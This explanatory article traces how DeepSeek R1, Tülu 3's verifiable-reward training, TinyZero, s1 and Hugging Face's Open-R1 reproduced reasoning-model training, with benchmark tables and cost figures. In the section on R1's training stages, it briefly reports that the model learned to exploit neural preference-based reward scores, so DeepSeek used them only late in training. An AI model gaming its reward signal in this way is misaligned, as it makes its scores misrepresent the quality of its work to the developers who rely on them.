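# Open reproductions of reasoning models and what their ease implies

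## What was there to reproduce, and how much of it was already public?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, for anyone to download, along with a paper on its training. Small teams reproduced parts of the result within days or weeks. TinyZero, for example, cost under $30, and s1 used 1,000 training examples. Reasoning models had been described as a new paradigm in AI, and the speed of these reproductions raises the question of which parts were new. At least the core training method was already public, since the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had published it, with code and data, two months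 before R1.

### From base model to reasoning model

Training a reasoning model starts with a base model, a model trained only to predict text. A base model can write plausible continuations of a maths problem, and some are correct solutions, but it doesn't consistently answer such problems. Developers have two main ways to train it to do so.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies questions with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. SFT therefore requires somebody who can already write a good solution, while RL requires only a way to tell good solutions from bad ones and a model that sometimes produces a good one.

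Distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers written by another model, usually a stronger one. It suits latecomers well because the stronger model's developer has already done the search that produced those answers.

### o1 and R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The research group Epoch AI lists it as a closed-weights model, meaning nobody outside the company can download it. It scored 31% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page, while models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between May and July that year scored between 6% and 10%.

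OpenAI disclosed little about how it had done this. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* attributed the result to a large-scale RL algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought, and reported that accuracy rose with more RL and with more thinking time per question. Outsiders had to guess the rest. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, made an early attempt in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. One open question was whether o1 ran an explicit search over many partial solutions, as game-playing programs do. *o1 a technical primer* suggested that it did not, and that RL had simply made the model better at searching inside a single chain of thought.

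R1 gave that guess a lot of support. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), published the day after R1's release, Lambert took the model as confirmation that o1 was an ordinary language model trained with a great deal of RL. R1 shows that such training is enough to produce a model of this kind, but not that OpenAI trained o1 that way.

DeepSeek trained two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, skipped SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it a short template asking for reasoning first and an answer second. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program gave separate rewards for a correct final answer and correct formatting, and nothing scored the reasoning in between. After 10,400 steps, accuracy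 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces had also become much longer, although no one had asked for length, and the model had begun to interrupt itself with "wait" and check its work.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. A "cold start" of SFT on a few thousand traces. DeepSeek took correct R1-Zero traces, had people rewrite some of them in a more conversational style, and used another model to rewrite the others to match.
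2. RL on reasoning problems, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces sampled from the stage 2 model, of which DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, and the remainder covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. A second round of RL, which mixed reasoning problems with general requests. For the general requests, neural networks trained to predict preferences supplied the scores. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model learned to exploit them.

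The purpose of each stage is fairly clear from the scores after it. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares its replies with another model's on everyday requests.

| Point in training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
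| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 (final) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

On AIME, the finished R1 scores 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The four stages mostly improved readability and general usefulness. Reproducing the reasoning itself required either the RL that produced R1-Zero or traces from a model already trained with such RL.

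### Three things "paradigm shift" can mean

People who called reasoning models a paradigm shift were making at least three separate claims, and how easily the models were reproduced counts against some of those claims much more than others.

One claim was that reasoning training had opened a new way to improve performance by scaling computation. OpenAI made this claim at o1's launch, and three of the o1 researchers repeated it in an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that earlier chatbots used about as much energy on two plus two as on the Riemann hypothesis. A reasoning model can use more on the harder question and do better as a result. The most enthusiastic version of the claim is in *o1 a technical primer*, whose writer thought this kind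 of scaling removed one of the last hard barriers to human-level AI.

The ability claim is that training gives the model skills its base model lacked. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Fortune (2024), called o1 "a new level of AI capability", but that describes the product and could be true even if the base model already had the skills. DeepSeek's researchers more specifically hypothesised that RL without human examples would lead to new reasoning capabilities, and described R1-Zero as developing advanced strategies on its own. Yet in the peer-reviewed version of the same paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation unlock it. The two descriptions are hard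 to reconcile, and researchers later ran experiments to decide between them.

The last item is what investors would call a moat, a secret that gives its owner a lasting lead. It is hard to find anyone who claimed outright that OpenAI had one. OpenAI's silence about its method implied that the method was worth guarding, but the evidence goes little further. The plainest statement on the subject is Lambert's denial in Interconnects, on R1's first full day in public. He wrote that "new technical recipes normally aren't moats", since a proof of concept or a leak usually gets the knowledge out. He had some standing to say so, because his team had already published a good part of this recipe.

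### Tülu 3 and verifiable rewards

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced and named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Ai2 released the Tülu 3 models, which are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, in November 2024, along with their weights, training data and code. The team trained them first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RLVR.

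RL for chatbots usually relies on a reward model, a neural network that scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the problem and puts its final answer in a box. The checker extracts that number and compares it with 77, and the working doesn't affect the score.

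Training then looks for the model that maximises

E[ v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

where x is a question, y is an answer that the model samples, and v is the verified reward: 10 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't. The team picked 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. The other term is a penalty for drift. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model as it was when this stage began, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first one's probabilities have moved from the second's. Its purpose is to stop the model from wrecking its other skills in pursuit of correct sums.

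The penalty is light. For a single answer, the drift is the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become. If training has made a correct answer 100 times more probable, the drift is about 4.6. The final 8-billion-parameter model used a β of 0.05, and multiplying the drift by β gives a penalty of 0.23 against a reward of 10. When the team lowered β, the models drifted further from their starting point, which usually reduced their average scores across all tests.

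The training set had 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 were grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 7,500 were competition problems from MATH. For both, the checker extracted the final answer and looked for an exact match. The other 14,973 were instructions with a constraint that a short program can test, such as a minimum length, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

Lambert and colleagues called RLVR a simplified form of existing ways of bootstrapping reasoning. They cited STaR (2022), in which a model generated reasoning and was then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. They also credited work that used the results of running code as the reward, and VinePPO (2024), which had applied right-or-wrong rewards to mathematics alone. They added the use of several kinds of checkable task at once, inside a recipe for a general-purpose model. Lambert's textbook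 describes learning from whether an answer is correct as nearly the textbook definition of RL.

### PPO and GRPO

How much a model should learn from a reward of 10 or 0 depends on how likely it was to answer correctly. A correct answer to a question it nearly always fails should change the model more than a correct answer to an easy one. RL algorithms therefore use an advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected. They raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage, lower it for the others, and limit the size of each update. The two algorithms that matter here differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

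Tülu 3 used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm from 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the text so far. This network is often about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also difficult when traces are long, because the model may correct a mistake 5,000 words after making it.

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does away with the value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

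advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. A reward of 10 instead of 1 would leave the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

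If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question. The same happens if all eight are right. GRPO therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. With 16 answers per question, as in R1-Zero's training, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer, while a model that solves it 1% of the time has about a 15% chance.

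GRPO was also already public. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it in February 2024, almost a year before R1, as a variant of PPO that saves memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) printed the formula again that December. GRPO also doesn't seem to be what made R1 work. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse at the default value of one setting but came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned it. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies GRPO on the grounds that it uses fewer resources and needs less tuning.

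### What RLVR did for Tülu 3

Ai2 released Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters in November 2024, and at 405 billion on 30 January 2025, ten days after R1. The table gives scores before and after the RLVR stage, with the size of each run in GPU-hours (the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran). IFEval is the instruction-following test from the R1 table.

| Model size | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | GPU-hours |
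|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 520 (8 GPUs, 65 hours) |
| 70B | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 2,880 (48 GPUs, 60 hours) |
| 405B | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 11,776 (256 GPUs, 46 hours) |

At 8B the improvements are real but small, and they came with a drop in the model's average safety score from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70B the scores hardly changed. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the 70B model was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K. They also noticed that it had barely moved from its starting point during the run, probably because they had set a low learning rate. In November 2024, these results gave readers little reason to expect the rival to o1 that appeared two months later.

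The 405B model looks more promising, with a gain of 7.4 points on MATH. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) likens this to DeepSeek's finding that larger models benefit more from RL. But part of the gain only reversed an earlier loss. The model scored 63.4 after SFT and fell to 59.9 during DPO, so RLVR left it 3.9 points above its earlier best. It is also hard to compare the gain across model sizes, because Ai2 trained the 405B model on MATH problems alone and the smaller ones on the full mixture. However, the run ended because Ai2 reached the limit of its computing budget, before the MATH score had levelled off.

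### What was different about R1

So a method very close to R1-Zero's was public, with working code, and it had raised scores by a few points in its inventors' experiments. DeepSeek's version raised a model's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on a much harder test. Three differences stand out.

DeepSeek started from a different base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this gave the model a large volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They also report that their first attempts, with smaller base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to improve scores on AIME, and that those models started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Size can't be the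 whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of the same sort of training, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Tülu 3 also allowed much shorter answers than R1-Zero. Its limit was 2,048 tokens, and an answer that had not finished by then got a reward of −10. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 after step 8,200, when accuracy and length both jumped. A model trained under Tülu 3's rules could not learn that thinking for 10,000 tokens helps, and the penalty encouraged it to keep answers short. It had also been through SFT and DPO before RL. Lambert suspected in Interconnects that such a model must unlearn its usual answer length before RL can increase it, which a base model doesn't have to do.

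The last difference is the amount of RL training. Lambert put R1-Zero's training at thousands of RL steps, against hundreds for Tülu 3 and about 50 for its 405B model. The published settings are consistent with his figures. Tülu 3's 8B model was set to train on 100,000 sampled answers in batches of 224, or about 450 steps, and its 70B model on 400,000 answers in batches of 640, or about 625 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers, or 5.3 million answers in total, with a length limit at least 16 times Tülu 3's.

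Neither team varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell from their reports how much each contributed. The three also depend on each other. Long traces don't help a model that starts repeating itself, and training for thousands of steps achieves little if the answers can't get longer. The comparison does suggest that by January 2025 a strong base model and the computing power to keep training were considerably scarcer than the algorithm. Lambert takes a similar view in his textbook, where he describes the change more as a reallocation of effort between the stages of training than as an entirely new kind of RL.

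## What did TinyZero get for under $30, and s1 from 1,000 examples?

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, Jiayi Pan and colleagues published TinyZero, a miniature version of R1-Zero's training that anyone could run for less than $30. It applied DeepSeek's RL method to a toy problem. A week later, a team from Stanford and other institutions released s1, a reasoning model trained on 1,000 examples. Instead of using RL, they trained it to imitate reasoning traces generated by a Google model.

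### TinyZero and the Countdown game

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A player might try 25 + 30 ÷ 3 − 4, which is 31, and then (30 − 25) × 4 + 3, which is 23. Moving the 3 inside the brackets gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

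The game suits this kind of training. A short program can check any answer, and the arithmetic is easy. But the solution is rarely obvious, so a model does better if it tries a combination, checks the result, and tries another if the first is wrong.

The reward depends only on the final answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, reran the experiment with GRPO and gave 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, and 0 for anything the checker could not read. For the first 88 steps, their model (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, or 3B) mostly learned to earn the 0.1 for formatting. This required finishing within the length limit and putting the answer in the right place, so long, rambling responses disappeared and the average length fell sharply. The model then began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations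 in each response, and responses got longer again.

Pan's team started from base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the 3B run needed two GPUs. Pan posted the main comparisons in a thread on X:

- The 0.5B model guessed an answer and stopped. Models from 1.5B up learned to search and to check their work, and scored much higher.
- A base model and a version already tuned to follow instructions ended at about the same level.
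- PPO, GRPO and PRIME (an RL algorithm that also scores intermediate steps) all worked.

The choice of model made a large difference, while the choice of algorithm made little, which agrees with DeepSeek's own comparison of PPO and GRPO. Pan cautioned that the team had validated the method only on Countdown, not on reasoning in general. Learning to solve arithmetic puzzles with four numbers doesn't necessarily make a model better at anything else, so TinyZero is not equivalent to a $30 version of R1.

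### What the Qwen models already had

The *TinyZero* project page describes the 3B model as developing self-verification and search "all on its own". Two groups investigated this claim within two months, and both found that these behaviors were due in large part to the starting model.

Gandhi and colleagues used TinyZero's code to train two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps of PPO. Both started out poor at Countdown. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

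To explain the gap, the researchers had another language model count four habits in the two models' answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four more often than the other model. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times larger but still rarely backtracked.

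That is only a correlation, so they tested for causation by fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then running the same RL. Llama now matched Qwen. When they instead used traces padded to the same length with meaningless placeholder text, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Most surprisingly, Llama did just as well when every solution in the fine-tuning set was wrong but the habits were present.

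This is good causal evidence, though it comes from one game and two small models. Qwen happened to have useful habits that RL could reinforce. The experiment also shows that a missing habit is easy to add. Continued pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for these habits also closed the gap, without any Countdown examples.

Liu and colleagues looked for the "aha moment", the popular name for R1-Zero learning to check its own work, in base models that had received no RL. They gave several of these models 500 MATH questions. Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families already wrote things like "recheck" and "let's try again", while Llama-3.1-8B never did. Most of this reflection was useless. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of it appeared in wrong answers, and sometimes it replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. On this account, RL on Countdown made an existing but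 mostly useless behavior helpful.

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, also reflects on its answers. In March, the same group ran it on the 500 questions for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and found plenty of self-reflection, including the line "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection were not reliably more accurate. Reflection can also do harm. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reported an "Oops moment" in which a model in RL training reached the right result, reflected, and changed it.

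The March paper gives two more reasons for caution about small reproductions. First, if a team starts RL with R1's prompt template, much of the rise in its training curve may come from undoing damage the template caused. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was placed in that template. Second, the researchers suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, in which case they are hardly base models in the usual sense.

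The other concerns answer length, which people often took as a sign that a model was learning to think. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets a push of −0.0058, but if it is 1,000 tokens long, each gets only −0.00058. Because the tokens in long wrong answers are penalised less, the model drifts towards such answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, answers still grew as the model improved, but they stopped growing once the reward levelled off. They found the same flaw in the PPO code of several open libraries, including veRL, on which Pan's team built TinyZero. Longer answers in such a run are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning, and the improved scores are much better evidence.

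### How s1 got down to 1,000 examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, asked for the simplest way to get both strong reasoning and test-time scaling, meaning accuracy that rises as the model spends more computation on its answer. They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were competition mathematics, but they also included 182 problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for every question. Then the team cut the pool down:

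1. For quality, they dropped questions where the request to Gemini had failed or the text had formatting problems, which left 51,581. They took 384 examples straight into the final set from sources they trusted.
2. For difficulty, they had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt the questions. They discarded any that either model solved, which left 24,496.
3. For diversity, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, strongly favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000.

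By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions in the resulting dataset, s1K, are correct. The team kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. The Countdown experiment with wrong solutions suggests that this was reasonable.

The s1 team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. That is about 7 GPU-hours (16 × 26 / 60), which would cost about $21 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

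In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, and budget forcing is a way of controlling how long the model thinks.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
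| o1-preview | not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | not public | 60.0 | – | – |
| R1's 32B distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Going from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME means solving 15 of 30 problems instead of 8, which is a large improvement for 26 minutes of training. The paper's headline claim that s1 beats o1-preview by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics refers to a relative gain. The gap is 12.1 percentage points, over an o1-preview score of 44.6. o1-preview is still well ahead on the science questions.

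DeepSeek's distilled model, which is the same size as s1 and also had no RL of its own, is clearly better on AIME. An appendix to the *s1* paper lists its score as 58.3, but a later independent test got 77.8, which looks more accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether training on 1,000 examples could ever match that model's performance.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. A model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the quality-filtered pool scored 36.7 on AIME. One trained on examples spread evenly over subjects, ignoring difficulty, scored 26.7, the same as the starting model. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave a score of 53.3, against 50.0 for s1K. That difference means little because AIME has only 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.3 points worse than s1K to 20 points better.

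Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that 1,000 examples were enough because the model had already seen large amounts of reasoning in pretraining, and fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. This is plausible because s1K contains only 4.7 million tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining, which is too few to teach the model much new mathematics.

But "activates" may make it sound too much like flipping a switch. If the ability was already in the model, how much of it training brought out depended heavily on which model wrote the reasoning traces. A week after s1, the team released s1.1, trained on the same 1,000 questions but with traces from R1 instead of Gemini. Without budget forcing, the score on AIME 2025, a newer set of 30 problems, rose from 26.7 to 50.0.

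### Budget forcing

A special marker separates a reasoning model's trace from its answer. Budget forcing interferes with that marker in one of two ways.

To make the model think less, the software counts tokens. When the trace reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

To make the model think more, the software blocks the marker that would end its trace and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues from there. In the paper's example, s1 is asked how many r's are in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter but skips one of the two adjacent r's and concludes that there are 2. After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, spells the word out again, and arrives at 3.

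Here is what repeated use of "Wait" does on the two AIME sets.

| "Wait" added | s1, AIME 2024 | s1, AIME 2025 | s1.1, AIME 2024 | s1.1, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50.0 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Once | 53.3 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Twice | 53.3 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Four times | 56.7 | 36.7 | – | – |

The rise from 50.0 to 56.7 represents two more problems solved out of 30. The model also solved three more on AIME 2025, which makes it less likely that the effect is pure luck. But Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can shift noticeably between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long trace can change the answer. The gains had flattened out by six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. For s1.1, the better model, "Wait" made no difference on either AIME set but raised the score by one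 point on MATH-500 and three on GPQA Diamond.

### Did s1 reproduce test-time scaling?

The *s1* paper presents its result as the first open reproduction of OpenAI's test-time scaling curves for o1. Accuracy does rise with test-time compute in its curve, but later work raises doubts about the cause.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of s1's scaling curve comes from cutting the model off at a token limit. If a problem needs 4,000 tokens of work and the model is stopped at 1,000, it will probably get the problem wrong. As the limit rises, more problems become solvable, so accuracy climbs. This happens with any model that writes out its working. Wu got the same shape from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1 started from, before any training on s1K.

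Adding "Wait" was much less dependable. s1's score went up at the fourth "Wait" and down at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Other models mostly repeated themselves. After its second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time, often after writing that it would recheck. There is no good rule for when to stop, because nobody knows in advance which "Wait" will leave the model on the right answer.

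Wu contrasts this with R1-Zero, whose answers grew longer and better together as RL went on. The comparison is not exact, because it sets one finished model under different limits against a model at different stages of training. Wu's underlying point still holds, since a cap can only keep a model below its best performance, while o1 was interesting because more computation raised that best.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used "Wait" to extend the thinking of three small models distilled from R1. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by about 16,000. They argue that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which at first gives a stuck model another chance at the right answer but eventually leads it away from answers that were already right. With the same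 token budget, sampling several separate answers and taking the most common one gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending the thinking.

That conflicts with the *s1* paper's view that one long chain beats voting. But the s1 team compared s1's long chains with votes among answers from the untuned Qwen model, so the comparison mixed the effect of the training with the effect of the method. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate "test-time scaling" into lengthening a single chain, choosing among many finished answers, and searching over unfinished ones. Budget forcing is the first kind, so a model that starts badly has to correct its mistake within the same chain.

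Some later results are more favorable to s1. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that under budget forcing, extra thinking kept helping on the hardest problems up to about 8,000 tokens and became harmful only beyond 12,000. s1 got its best AIME score at an average of 7,320 tokens. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) takes the rise from 50 to 57% as evidence that a model can present a finished-looking answer before it has finished reasoning. The raspberry example shows that this can happen, but the rise amounts to two AIME problems, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

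The s1 team hoped that budget forcing might extrapolate further on a model trained with RL. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tried this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that they had trained with GRPO under a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. They added "Wait" up to four times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the AIME score changed by 0.0 points. The low training limit probably explains much of this. RL had taught the model to fit its reasoning within that limit, and it scored 30 points below its starting model when both had 64,000 tokens available. Tülu 3's even lower limit may have had a similar effect. The result doesn't show what adding "Wait" would do for a model trained with a high limit, as R1-Zero was.

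The other half of budget forcing, making a model stop thinking and answer, has held up better. Before this RL, the Qwen3.5 model often ran out of tokens without answering. Forcing it to answer at 4,000 tokens raised its score by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. So s1 gave people a cheap and useful way to control how long a model thinks, plus a small and unreliable gain from making it think longer, but it did not reproduce the training that makes long thinking improve answers.

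### What the prices leave out

Both projects' figures cover only the last step of training. Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the Qwen2.5 models and, in s1's case, to tune one to follow instructions. Gandhi's results show that this earlier training matters even for the $30 run, since Llama reached only half of Qwen's accuracy with the same code and number of steps.

s1 also needed a teacher. Google had paid to develop Gemini's reasoning, and DeepSeek had paid for R1's, which s1.1 then borrowed. The 7 GPU-hours don't include the 59,000 traces that Gemini wrote so that the team could keep 1,000 of them, or the two Qwen models' attempts at the questions, or Claude's grading of those attempts. They also leave out the 394 GPU-hours spent on the full pool, which is how the team found out that it could manage with 7.

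## How quickly did the method spread, and what did the open projects not copy?

On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects that reasoning research would now move quickly and more openly. The R1 paper gave the field a clear reference to work from, as the GPT-2 paper had for pretraining and the InstructGPT paper had for instruction tuning. Until then, people working on reasoning had only blog posts, which Lambert thought might be misleading. He saw R1 as further evidence that training recipes don't protect a lab from competitors.

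R1 was also much cheaper to use. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. At those prices, a 10,000-token response cost 60 cents from o1 and about 2 cents from R1. R1 was not necessarily 27 times cheaper to run, though. Lambert thought OpenAI's price was due partly to the cost of serving long responses and partly to OpenAI having been the only seller. He expected a price war.

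Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model called Kimi 1.5 on the same day as R1, so at least two companies outside OpenAI had worked out how to train one before DeepSeek's paper came out. A week later, in another post, *Why reasoning models will generalize*, Lambert wrote that he expected the benefits to extend beyond mathematics and code.

### Open-R1's three steps

DeepSeek had kept R1's training data and RL software to itself. Lambert called the data "absolutely crucial" and wanted open versions of it. Hugging Face, the company behind the most widely used website for sharing open models, started Open-R1 that January to build the missing pieces. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) sets out three steps:

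1. Copy R1's distilled models. DeepSeek had fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on examples produced with R1, and Hugging Face would collect its own traces from R1 and do the same.
2. Copy the pure RL run that produced R1-Zero. Hugging Face expected this to require large new datasets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages of training.

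The first step began well, and by 2 February Hugging Face had the first parts of its training and testing code working. On 10 February, three weeks after R1's release, it published 220,000 of R1's traces on mathematics problems and reported that models trained on them matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. In March it released 100,000 of R1's solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on those solutions beat R1 on a new set of problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, so a model can sometimes outperform the one that generated its training data in a narrow field.

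Hugging Face declared step 1 complete on 26 May 2025, when it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 verified traces covering mathematics, code and science. It also released OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained on those traces. According to Open R1's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, the team started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that it had adapted to handle 32,000 tokens of text, and used only SFT. The table compares OpenR1-Distill-7B with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

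| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The two models are close on three of the tests, but DeepSeek's is 4.5 points ahead on MATH-500, or about 22 of its 500 questions. Hugging Face gave each model four attempts at every question, and the gap is too large to be luck in the sampling. So the copy was good, but not quite as complete as Hugging Face suggested in saying that it "replicates the reasoning capabilities" of DeepSeek's model.

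OpenR1-Distill-7B's lead of 1.4 points on AIME means very little. It would be behind DeepSeek's own 7B model if that model were given the 55.5 that DeepSeek reported. Hugging Face got 50.8 when it reran DeepSeek's model for a separate comparison. It also got 63.0 for DeepSeek's distilled 70B Llama model, against a reported 70.0.

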